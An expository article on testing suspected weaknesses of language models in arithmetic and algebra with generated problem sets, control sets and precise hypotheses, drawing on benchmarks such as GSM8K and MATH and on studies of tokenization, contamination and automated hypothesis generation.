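# Testing Suspected Weaknesses of Language Models in Arithmetic and Algebra with Generated Problems

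## What targeted tests of arithmetic and algebra are for

A targeted test of a language model is a set of problems that a researcher builds to find out whether the model has a particular weakness. In arithmetic and algebra, the suspected weakness might be subtraction with borrowing, or word problems with many steps. The researcher generates problems that require the skill in question and similar problems that do not, then compares the model's results on the two kinds.

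Most published scores come not from targeted tests but from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of mixed problems that yield a single percentage. A score of 80% means that the model failed a fifth of the problems, but it doesn't show why. A model can get an ordinary word problem wrong by misreading the story as easily as by multiplying incorrectly, and both errors lower the score equally.

### Two benchmarks and what their scores hide

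Two benchmarks from 2021 recur throughout the research on this subject. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary calculation, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, labeled by subject (seven in all) and by difficulty from 1 to 5. Every solution puts its final answer in a marked box so a program can grade answers.

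Language models in 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems in MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to a handful of university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The medallist missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors, but a reader could not tell that from the score.

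Suppose two models take a benchmark of 100 word problems. Half of the problems have short stories and large numbers, and the other half have long stories and small numbers.

| | Short story, large numbers | Long story, small numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% |
| Model B | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 70% |

A calculator would probably help Model B a good deal and do almost nothing for Model A, yet their scores are identical.

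Real models differ in this way too. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), three commercial models came within 0.4% of one another in overall accuracy, but one of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares pairs of open-weight models whose overall accuracies are within five percentage points. The median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the median gap within broad skill categories was 5.02, about four times as large. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in overall accuracy but not in an average of absolute gaps. Even so, a fourfold difference means that overall accuracy hides a lot about how the models differ.

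An easy remedy is to sort an existing benchmark's problems by skill and score each group separately. This helps, but the groups are often small, and their problems often involve several skills. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the skills in 9,523 benchmark problems and found an average of 2.9 skills per problem. After they merged similar labels into 100 skills, 36% of those skills had fewer than ten problems each. A researcher who wants several hundred problems that differ in only one respect will rarely find them in a benchmark built for another purpose, and so usually has to make them.

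### Testing one capability at a time

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of this approach for language systems in *Beyond Accuracy*. They borrowed the idea of behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers check what a program does with chosen inputs and ignore its internal workings. Their method, CheckList, organises tests in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as negation, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases aimed at one behaviour. An invariance test changes a part of the input that should not affect the output, such as a place name. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction.

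To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues took a sentence such as "I didn't love the food", replaced parts of it with slots, and filled the slots from word lists. A commercial program that judges whether a text is positive or negative failed on 76.4% of the resulting sentences. In a study with practitioners, those who had CheckList, the group's testing tool, wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

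All three types of test also work for mathematics. Changing the names in a word problem should not change the answer, and raising a price should raise the bill. Mathematics also has an advantage over sentiment analysis, because a program can compute the right answer to each new problem, so nobody has to label it by hand.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model, the *target model*, fails at subtraction when it must borrow across zeros. This suspicion is a *weakness hypothesis*, a statement precise enough to predict which problems the model will get wrong. It predicts errors on 70002 − 38465 but not on 79986 − 38465, which requires no borrowing.

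A *template* is a problem text with slots, here "Compute {a} − {b}", and a *generator* is a program or language model that produces new problems on demand, often from templates. Hendrycks and colleagues made training material with 100 generator scripts, each of which produced about 50,000 exercises on one topic. Cobbe and colleagues avoided templates in GSM8K because they wanted variety. A targeted test instead needs problems that differ only in the suspected difficulty. In this subtraction template, the number of zeros to borrow across sets the *difficulty level*.

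The *control set* consists of problems that match the test problems in everything except the suspected cause of failure. If the suspected cause is borrowing, 79986 − 38465 is an imperfect control for 70002 − 38465. Its numbers have the same lengths and it needs no borrowing, but it also has no zeros, so the zeros themselves might explain a gap in accuracy between the two sets. A second difference of this kind is a *confound*. Adding problems such as 70002 − 30001, which keep the zeros and need no borrowing, helps to separate the two explanations.

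The *solve rate* is the share of problems that the target model answers correctly, judged against the *answer key*, the list of reference answers. Answer keys can be wrong. In one of the three sample problems in Cobbe and colleagues' paper, six people at a party have 36 sodas. Three of them drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, so they drink 22 and leave 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and gives 11 as the number left. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 300 GSM8K problems, discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more.

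Models read and write text in units called *tokens*, which need not match individual digits. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 receives a run of digits split into groups of three from the left, so 70002 becomes 700 and 02. A test that uses longer numbers therefore also changes where they are split, and the splits, rather than their length, may cause the errors.

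A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Writing these steps can greatly change the result. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answer GSM8K problems directly, it solved 5.2% of them, compared with 20.6% with written steps. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite on MATH in the same year: their models did worse when they wrote out solutions first. A test therefore has to keep this condition the same throughout and report whether the model wrote out steps. Written steps can also show where an error lies. In an example from Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a model works correctly to a result of 5 but then gives 6 as its final answer, so a grader who sees only the final answer will wrongly attribute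 the failure to the algebra.

*Tool use* means the model passes part of the work to another program. The GSM8K models of 2021 already had a calculator that ran when they wrote a calculation in a special format. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution allowed, and it usually calculated with short Python scripts. It still made mistakes when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result. When a tool is available, a subtraction test mostly measures whether the model calls the tool and copies correctly.

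*Contamination* means that the test problems were in the model's training data, so a right answer may come from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and reproduced the rest of more than half of them. This check gives false alarms because the end of a problem is sometimes easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that models given the first 80% of each problem from the 2026 AIME, an American competition, completed 6.2% of the problems word for word, although every model in the study was trained before the competition took place. A signal specific to the Qwen2.5 family remained even after comparison with other model families.

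Generated problems avoid most of this contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small models on GSM8K with a contamination detector, which flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of the samples. The detector flagged nothing in a variant that kept the wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operators. However, the protection depends on the range of numbers used, because any large model has probably seen every sum of two single digits many times.

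### From suspicion to conclusion

A targeted test begins with an observation, often a single odd answer, which the researcher restates as a weakness hypothesis. The researcher then builds a generator that produces test problems at several difficulty levels along with a control set, and checks the answer key independently. Before running the test, the researcher chooses the sample size and decides whether the model may write out steps or use tools, and afterwards compares the solve rates. If the rate falls as the suspected factor rises, and stays level on the control set, the hypothesis has survived a test that could have refuted it. The wrong answers are also worth examining, since answering 41537 to 70002 − 38465 (the right answer is 31537) suggests one forgotten borrow, while a random number suggests a different cause. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026)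 describes a similar progression in research on such failures as a whole, from simple, intuitive tests to larger systematic evaluations.

### Why test elementary mathematics in late 2026

Both benchmarks have become too easy for the leading models. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated in 2021 that reaching 40% on MATH would take an impractical number of parameters, around 10³⁵. By April 2026, the highest MATH-500 score listed in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) was 96.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations in general as "outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

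Models now do research mathematics. In August, the mathematician Gowers (2026) called OpenAI's solutions to ten major problems "extraordinarily impressive", but doubted that models were better than all humans at every aspect of the subject (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). OpenAI released hundreds more solutions in October (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with the company's models. The proof was 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*) and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof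 of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Models with advanced ability have made elementary errors for some time, as the olympiad medallist did. Bie and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 became less accurate at addition as the numbers grew longer. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that a model gave 32 as the sum of 4+3+2+1+5+3+4+6, which is 28, and that another solution counted one term twice. Newer models have replaced those tested, so these weaknesses are only suspected in a current model until it is tested.

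Many models in use also score far below the best ones. The best models scored about 95% on GSM8K by early 2025, but *DCR* (2025) reports 59.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and 38.0% after adjusting for contamination. The adjustment only scales the score down by the estimated share of contamination, so the result is a guess at how the model would do on unseen problems. A generator can supply unseen problems to measure this directly.

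In production, anyone who needs correct arithmetic should usually give the model a calculator, and Bie and colleagues concede that tools or extra training could probably fix the difficulties they found. Targeted tests are still useful because some models run without tools, and a calculator doesn't help a model that has set up the wrong equation.

Reliability is a stronger reason for targeted tests. Once models score 90 or 95% on a benchmark, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on the answer key and move on to a harder benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up 15 such benchmarks and found that models still failed some valid questions, including elementary word problems. Some failures followed a pattern, as when several models were asked which of two events came second and named the first more than 85% of the time. A weakness that narrow barely changes an average score, but it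 matters to anyone whose work consists of that kind of question, and a few hundred generated problems will expose it.

Finally, elementary arithmetic is one of the few tasks simple enough for researchers to follow inside a model. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), cited by Bie and colleagues, traced the circuits that language models use to add short numbers and found several separate, flawed mechanisms that together push the model towards the right answer. They studied answers that the model computes in one pass, with each number a single token. If a model adds this way, its errors should cluster where the mechanisms favour different answers, and a generator can produce as many of those cases as the experiment needs.

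## Choosing a suspected weakness and stating it precisely

Most suspicions about a model come from one of four sources: how developers train models, how models receive numbers, earlier reports of failure, and the topics schools teach. (A language model can propose suspicions too.) Each source has produced some hypotheses that held up and others that turned out to be wrong or outdated.

### Suspicions from training

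Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that such a model should do better on tasks that appear often in that text than on rarer tasks that are no harder. One of their tests compared two linear functions, "multiply by 9/5 and add 32" and "multiply by 7/5 and add 31". The first is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages show a number next to its converted value. The second is rare because it has no special use. Given the same inputs for both, GPT-4 solved 33% of the common problems and none of the rare ones.

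However, the two functions give different outputs for the same input, so the Fahrenheit answers may simply have been numbers that occur more often in text. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the test with inputs chosen so that both functions gave the same answers. GPT-4 solved 44% of the common problems and still none of the rare ones.

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. Lists of numbers served as a control because ascending and descending order are about equally common in text. GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. If it had trouble with reversal as such, it should have shown a gap on the number lists too.

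A year later the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, including the linear functions. But its scores were close to 100%, too high to show whether the weakness remained. So they made two of the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort lists in which every word starts with "i", and o1 again did better on the common versions.

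They also counted the tokens in o1's hidden chain of thought. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. For the linear functions, the token counts were almost equal, and nobody tested a harder version of that task, so it is unclear whether o1 kept some preference for the Celsius formula.

### Suspicions from tokens

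GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, like GPT-5, split a long number into groups of three digits from the left. In 8302080 + 3529456, the addends are split as 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and the answer, 11831536, as 118|315|36. The first group is in ten-thousands in the addends but in hundred-thousands in the answer, so the groups don't line up. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) suspected that this misalignment causes errors. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, forces the split to run from the right, which lines the groups up. On 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

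Two obvious rival explanations did not fit the results. The first was that numbers with commas may be more familiar from training text, the kind of effect McCoy and colleagues had found. But spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same positions worked about as well, even though numbers like 8#302#080 are rare in text. The second was that separators add tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers. But when Singh and Strouse placed the separators from the left, the prompt had the same number of tokens as with commas, and the improvement disappeared.

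The effect shrank in a later version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. It is still reasonable to suspect it in newer models, because Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 adds more accurately when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three, in which case splitting the digits from the left or the right gives the same groups.

Tokens don't explain every addition error, though. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes failures at adding several numbers to a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead, and reports this limitation in all the models it examined, regardless of how they split numbers into tokens. Changing the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) isn't an easy fix either. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* compares three alternatives with the standard kind and finds that none achieved a better trade-off between arithmetic and language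 ability.

### Suspicions from failure reports

Published failures are the easiest source of suspected weaknesses, because somebody has already seen the model go wrong. Song and colleagues group the arithmetic failures in their survey into counting, basic arithmetic and word problems. In multiplication, accuracy falls quickly as the numbers grow, and models have particular trouble with the middle digits of the product. Models have also failed to give the last digit of a product while getting the first digit right, which is odd because the last digit should be easier, since it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The survey also lists proposed causes that could each become a hypothesis, including tokens and training data for counting, and heuristics and limited numerical precision for arithmetic.

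Reports of model failures go out of date quickly. Song and colleagues write that robust counting "remains elusive", even for reasoning models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting task on which six models together scored 80.3% with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set to high. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The task had only five items, so it can't show whether models count reliably in general. But anyone who had relied on older reports to build a letter-counting test for those Claude models would have wasted the effort. It takes a few minutes to try a reported failure on the target model first, with and without a chain of thought.

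### Suspicions from school

A school curriculum is one source of suspected weaknesses. It lists skills roughly in order of difficulty, and teachers know the typical mistakes for each, such as errors in borrowing across zeros in subtraction. Model developers have long used school material more loosely. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the SAT and the GRE, which are American admissions exams, and several popular benchmarks draw on tests written for people.

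McCoy and colleagues object that such tests mostly show where models resemble people, and can miss weaknesses that people don't have. For example, a pupil who can multiply by 9/5 and add 32 can also multiply by 7/5 and add 31, so a teacher would not think to compare the two.

The school order of difficulty can also be wrong for a model. Sums with more carries are harder for children, but Singh and Strouse found no trend in GPT-3.5's accuracy as the number of carries rose. Bie and colleagues, however, traced many errors of later models to carries, so a topic that children find hard can be a weakness in some models and not in others.

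### What a usable hypothesis contains

"GPT-4 is bad at unusual functions" is hard to refute, because almost any failure seems to fit it and any success can be put down to a function that wasn't unusual enough. A hypothesis that can fail needs five parts. For the linear functions they would be:

| Part | Linear-function test |
|---|---|
| Factor | How often the function appears in training text |
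| Direction | Lower solve rate on the rare function |
| Comparison | 9x/5 + 32 against 7x/5 + 31, with equal inputs, then with equal outputs |
| Conditions | GPT-4, a prompt that asks for a single number, no tools |
| Refuting result | Similar solve rates on both functions, with neither near 0% or 100% |

When people state a suspected weakness, they tend to leave out test conditions such as the exact wording of the prompt, even though these can change the result substantially. GPT-4 applied the Celsius formula much more accurately when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. It also improved when McCoy and colleagues added an almost uninformative sentence saying that the task was to return an answer based on an input. In another test, GPT-4 solved 46% of three-digit multiplications written in digits, 39% of the same problems in lowercase words, and 17% in words with alternating capitals.

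Whether the model writes out steps also matters. Singh and Strouse used worked examples to get GPT-3.5 to repeat each problem with commas in the numbers before answering, and it did nearly as well as when the original problem included the commas. The token hypothesis therefore holds for this model when it answers directly, but mostly stops holding when it rewrites the numbers first. Tools can also hide a weakness, as code execution largely did for addition in Bie and colleagues' tests.

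Two equal scores count against a hypothesis only if the model could have scored differently on the two sets. The first o1 results were probably too close to the maximum score for that. When GPT-3.5 encoded text in simple ciphers, it scored close to zero on both the common and the rare cipher, so the similar scores meant little. A short pilot will usually show whether the problems are too easy or too hard. The researcher should also decide before the main run how small a gap would count as no gap, because afterwards it is tempting to read a three-point difference as support.

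### Three meanings of "weak at modular arithmetic"

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic with remainders. For example, 146 mod 7 is 6, because 146 is 20 × 7 with 6 left over. Suppose a model does badly on a set of competition problems about remainders and a researcher notes that it is "weak at modular arithmetic". This could mean any of the following:

- The model is weak at the operation: it can't reliably find a remainder, however the question is put.
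- The model is weak at the notation: it can find remainders but goes wrong when it sees "mod".
- The model is weak at number theory: it can find remainders and read "mod", but doesn't know how to solve a problem in which remainders are only one ingredient.

(The phrase can mislead in a literature search, too. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, study something else entirely: separate groups of neurons that work on the units, tens and hundreds of a sum.)

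Four problem sets are enough to distinguish the three weaknesses. One example from each set appears below, with the result to expect if the model has only one of these weaknesses.

| Example | Operation | Notation | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 57 + 89? | right | right | right |
| What remainder does 57 + 89 leave on division by 7? | wrong | right | right |
| What is (57 + 89) mod 7? | wrong | wrong | right |
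| Which is the smallest positive integer that leaves remainder 6 on division by 7 and remainder 2 on division by 5? | wrong | right | wrong |

The answers are 146, 6, 6 and 27. The plain addition checks whether the model can do the part of the work that doesn't involve remainders. A generator can use the same numbers in the first three forms, so that only the question differs between those sets. It should leave out cases such as (2 + 3) mod 7, where the sum is smaller than 7 and the answer is the sum itself.

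The number-theory set is harder to control because its remainders involve small numbers, so a model that struggles only with larger ones might get them right. It helps to add a set that supplies a candidate answer and asks the model only to check it, such as whether 27 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7 and remainder 2 when divided by 5. A model that passes the check but can't find 27 lacks a method for the search. Real models will rarely match a column of the table exactly, since they can have two of these weaknesses at once and solve rates are seldom 0% or 100%.

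Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came close to running this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. These questions require modular addition but are worded without it. In the example, August is month 8, 8 + 6 is 14, and 14 − 12 is 2, which is February. Llama answered 65.3% of the month questions correctly, 71.4% of the weekday questions and 70.8% of the hour questions. It did worse on explicit prompts of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", even when k was 7, 12 or 24 and the sums covered the same range as in the calendar questions.

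Llama may be weak at the notation, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The problems about months and hours avoid the word "mod", but they also have a familiar setting, and Llama may have learned many of the answers from text about dates and times. Problems that ask for remainders in plain words without a calendar, as in the second row of the table, would settle the question. If Llama did as badly on those as on the "mod" prompts, the notation would not be the cause.

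Llama was also weak at calendar questions that required subtracting 12 from the sum. It got every month question right when the count stayed within the year, but only 55.0% when the count ran past December. Accuracy was about 31% for sums between 24 and 36, which require subtracting 12 twice. Addition was not the main problem, since Llama solved 97.2% of ordinary sums up to 100 + 100.

Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying part of the model's internal state from a month question into a plain addition problem and checking what number it produced. For month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, this produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". So the model often had the right sum but failed to turn it into a month. A better hypothesis than "weak at modular arithmetic" would be that Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly, adds correctly but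 often fails to reduce the sum, and fails more often the more times it has to subtract the cycle length.

Addition in base 7 is another way to test the operation without the word "mod". In base 7 the digits run from 0 to 6, and a column that adds up to 7 or more carries. To add 66 and 50, the second column gives 6 + 5 = 11, which is one 7 and 4 left over, so the answer is 146. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints a response that gives 116 instead, the ordinary base-10 sum. The response mentions base 7 and starts to divide 11 by 7, so the model had begun to reduce the sum before it gave the base-10 result. The answer alone would suggest that the model ignored the base.

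Ordinary addition makes a good control set here. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 50 problems for every combination of base (7 or 10), operation (addition or multiplication) and length from one to ten digits. Two random digits produce a carry about 43% of the time in base 7 and 45% in base 10, so a large gap between the bases in addition is unlikely to come from the number of carries.

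### How broad the hypothesis should be

A broad label such as "weak at adding long numbers" usually hides the cause of the errors. The label fits GPT-3.5, which got about a quarter of Singh and Strouse's problems wrong when the numbers were written without commas. But when they sorted the problems by the length of the answer, the model solved only 8.25% of those in which the sum had more digits than either addend, and about 94% of the rest. If the numbers in their 90 problems were evenly spread, about 23% of the sums would be longer than both addends, which is enough to account for most of the errors.

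Narrowing down a suspected weakness usually takes several steps. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tests small models that learned two-digit addition in a fixed layout, such as 49+07=056, on three-digit addition. Failure could come from the wider layout, the larger numbers or the carries. One set of problems therefore writes the old two-digit numbers in the new layout. Others use true three-digit numbers, first without a carry into the hundreds (241+320=0561), then with one (289+173=0462), and finally with a carry into the thousands (782+289=1071). Each set adds one difficulty, so a researcher can see where the model starts to fail. The errors that remained at the late stage depended on the carries.

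A hypothesis can also become so narrow that it hardly matters outside the test. For example, few people ask a chatbot to add two seven-digit numbers without commas. The finding is still useful because it points to a cause, misaligned tokens, that may affect other tasks with long numbers, but testing whether it does requires separate problems.

*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) shows how to test such a claim. The system Jev could pick out the right answer to an arithmetic problem but often failed to reject the wrong answers when the right one was missing. The study compares the two situations across 15 kinds of task. In capacity problems, such as finding that 96 people in groups of up to 14 need 7 groups, Jev scored 18 out of 20 with the right answer present and 2 out of 20 without it. In calendar arithmetic, its score fell from 12 to 0. But it scored 20 out of 20 on unit conversion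 in both situations, and had no trouble with scheduling or chains of rules.

With 20 cases per task, these results can only show large differences, but they are enough to rule out both "Jev can't reject wrong answers", which is too broad, and "Jev can't reject wrong answers to bare sums", which is too narrow. It is usually best to start, as here, with a narrow hypothesis that isolates a cause, and then test the same cause in the kinds of problem that people bring to the model.

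## Letting a language model propose the weaknesses

So far, people have proposed the suspected weaknesses. A language model can also propose them, by reading problems that the target model got wrong and describing what they have in common. It can read far more failures than a person would, and it might notice a pattern that nobody thought to look for. But it might also give a plausible name to failures that have no common cause.

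Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, automated the whole process, from collecting failures to writing new problems. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in December 2024. It solved only 45% of a set of problems aimed at a hypothesized weakness in modular arithmetic, compared with 77% of the MATH benchmark. The paper's appendix includes the prompts, the hypotheses and many of the problems, so readers can check how well the 45% score supports the hypothesis.

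### Collecting the failures

Fu and colleagues had Llama attempt each MATH problem five times and kept only the problems it got wrong every time. Llama's output is partly random, so one wrong answer may be bad luck, and five in a row are better evidence of a real difficulty. Llama still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five attempts at a problem that it solves one time in five on average.

This filter also collects problems that the model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. A wrong entry in the answer key produces five failures out of five, and so does a grading program that rejects a correct answer because of its format. Anyone who copies this step should read a sample of the failures before asking a model to explain them.

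### How HypoGeniC proposes and scores hypotheses

To look for patterns in the failures, Fu and colleagues used HypoGeniC, an algorithm that Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (2024). It takes examples with labels and searches for sentences that predict the label. In one artificial test, each example described a customer's clothes, the label was the colour of the shoes the customer bought, and the hidden rule was that the shoes match the shirt. The algorithm has four steps:

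1. A language model reads a few labelled examples and proposes some hypotheses.
2. For each further example, the algorithm selects the hypotheses with the highest rewards, and a language model uses each one separately to predict the label.
3. The algorithm updates the rewards. If enough of the hypotheses gave a wrong prediction, it puts the example in a pool of unexplained cases.
4. When the pool is full (at ten examples in Zhou and colleagues' experiments), the language model proposes new hypotheses from it. The algorithm then empties the pool and keeps the best of the old and new hypotheses.

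The reward of a hypothesis is

c/n + α√(log t / n)

where n is the number of examples on which the algorithm has tried the hypothesis, c is the number of correct predictions, t is the number of examples processed so far, and α is a constant that the researcher chooses. The first term is the hypothesis's accuracy, and the second is a bonus for hypotheses with few trials. Suppose α is 0.5 and t is 100. A hypothesis with 40 correct predictions out of 50 gets 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95, while one with 3 out of 5 gets 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08. The second therefore ranks higher for now, even though it has been less accurate, because five trials are too few to dismiss it. The formula comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between machines with unknown odds.

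Every model that Zhou and colleagues tried found the shirt rule. They also tested HypoGeniC on fake hotel reviews and on the popularity of headlines and tweets. Its hypotheses led to more accurate predictions than showing a model three examples did, by an average of 13.9% for reviews, 3.3% for headlines and 24.9% for tweets. The figure for tweets is inflated because safety refusals lowered some of the comparison scores. Zhou and colleagues left out mathematics because they considered mathematical hypotheses hard to express in ordinary language. They also warned that a model may apply a good hypothesis badly, so the accuracy of the predictions may not reflect the quality of the hypothesis.

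### Hypotheses limited to a list of topics

Fu and colleagues avoided the language difficulty by accepting only hypotheses that name topics from a fixed list. Their prompt forbids hypotheses that include reasons, conditions or references to a particular step of the solution. One example it gives of a bad hypothesis is that the model fails on function evaluation "especially when dealing with composite functions and inverses".

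This rules out the most precise hypotheses. Feucht and colleagues traced Llama-3.1-8B's calendar errors to the step of reducing the sum, but from the same errors HypoGeniC could only have produced the hypothesis that the model was weak at modular arithmetic.

Fu and colleagues did vary how finely the list divides mathematics, which they call its granularity. They compared five lists:

- The extremely low granularity list has seven subjects, such as algebra and geometry.
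- The low granularity list has seven groups of skills, one of which is "modular arithmetic, divisibility, integer properties".
- The mid granularity list breaks such groups into topics, such as function composition or circle theorems.
- The high granularity list goes down to single techniques, such as solving a linear congruence.
- The baseline list has more than 100 skills, which Fu and colleagues took from *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, a project that prompts a model with random pairs of skills. Many entries overlap, and five of them are about complex numbers.

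They ran HypoGeniC with three different language models and chose GPT-4.1-mini, whose hypotheses scored highest. They kept 15 hypotheses from each list and used two of them to generate problems.

It is unclear how much the failures influence the proposed topics. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) treats a model's hypotheses as samples from what is already plausible to it given the scientific literature. GPT-4.1-mini's training data probably includes claims that language models struggle with modular arithmetic, so it might propose that topic without seeing any failures. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) ran HypoGeniC both with and without example data. The same comparison would take little effort here, and if both runs produced the same topics, the failures would have contributed little.

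### Writing the new problems

Llama wrote the new problems itself. Its prompt included a statement that students were likely to fail on the topic, a request for challenging problems with one definite answer each, and a suggestion to combine several steps or skills in a problem. Combining them makes problems harder, but it also makes it harder to tell which skill caused a failure.

Fu and colleagues used the target model, Llama, as the generator because more capable models wrote much harder problems from the same prompts, which would have affected the comparison. But this meant Llama had to write problems on topics it was supposedly bad at, and they acknowledge that it produced more flawed problems when the hypothesis had a high score.

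They then removed problems that were invalid, incorrect, incomplete or ambiguous, along with requests for proofs. They used three stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, to produce the answer key, and checked it by comparing the models' answers and by hand. A short program could have computed the answers to most of these problems. Finally, they drew 20 problems at random for each hypothesis and gave them to Llama.

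### The ten solve rates

The table shows the two hypotheses from each list, with the HypoGeniC score and Llama's solve rate on the resulting problems. The score is the hypothesis's accuracy, without the bonus for few trials.

| List | Supposed weakness | Score | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Calculation and conversion | 0.8177 | 90% |
| Baseline | Coordinate geometry and transformations, with graphs | 0.8158 | 95% |
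| Extremely low | Geometry combined with algebra | 0.8344 | 70% |
| Extremely low | Prealgebra and algebra | 0.8295 | 90% |
| Low | Modular arithmetic, divisibility, integer properties | 0.8227 | 45% |
| Low | Spatial reasoning and geometric theorems | 0.8226 | 60% |
| Mid | Function evaluation and composition | 0.8231 | 90% |
| Mid | Linear equations and systems | 0.8200 | 95% |
| High | Function evaluation and basic transformations | 0.7938 | 55% |
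| High | Integer arithmetic | 0.7875 | 95% |

Four sets were harder for Llama than MATH, and six were easier. The ten solve rates average 78.5%, slightly above the 77% for MATH, so targeting supposed weaknesses did not make the problems harder overall.

Even the comparison with 77% is loose, because that figure comes from Meta, and Fu and colleagues ran Llama with a penalty on repeated tokens. The penalty might hurt a model's written algebra, which repeats the same symbols from line to line. Fu and colleagues could have used the five attempts at each MATH problem to calculate a solve rate under the same settings, both overall and for number theory alone.

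A larger gap in the design is the lack of a control set. Fu and colleagues could have used the same prompt without a hypothesis, or with a topic that Llama handles well. Without such a control, the 45% might mean that Llama is unusually weak at modular arithmetic, or that a request for challenging number theory produces harder problems for any model than a request for challenging arithmetic.

### Do higher scores give harder problems?

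Fu and colleagues conclude that a hypothesis's score is "a reliable predictor of problem difficulty" because, in all five pairs, the hypothesis with the higher score gave the harder problems. If the scores were unrelated to difficulty, this would happen at most about once in 32 tries. But in two of the pairs the results were 90% and 95%, a difference of one problem out of 20, and Fu and colleagues note that sets this small are sensitive to noise.

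The pattern mostly disappears across all ten sets. The two highest scores in the table go with solve rates of 70% and 90%, while the second-lowest goes with 55%. The rank correlation between score and solve rate is about −0.33, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with harder problems. With only ten sets, the correlation would have to be about −0.65 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

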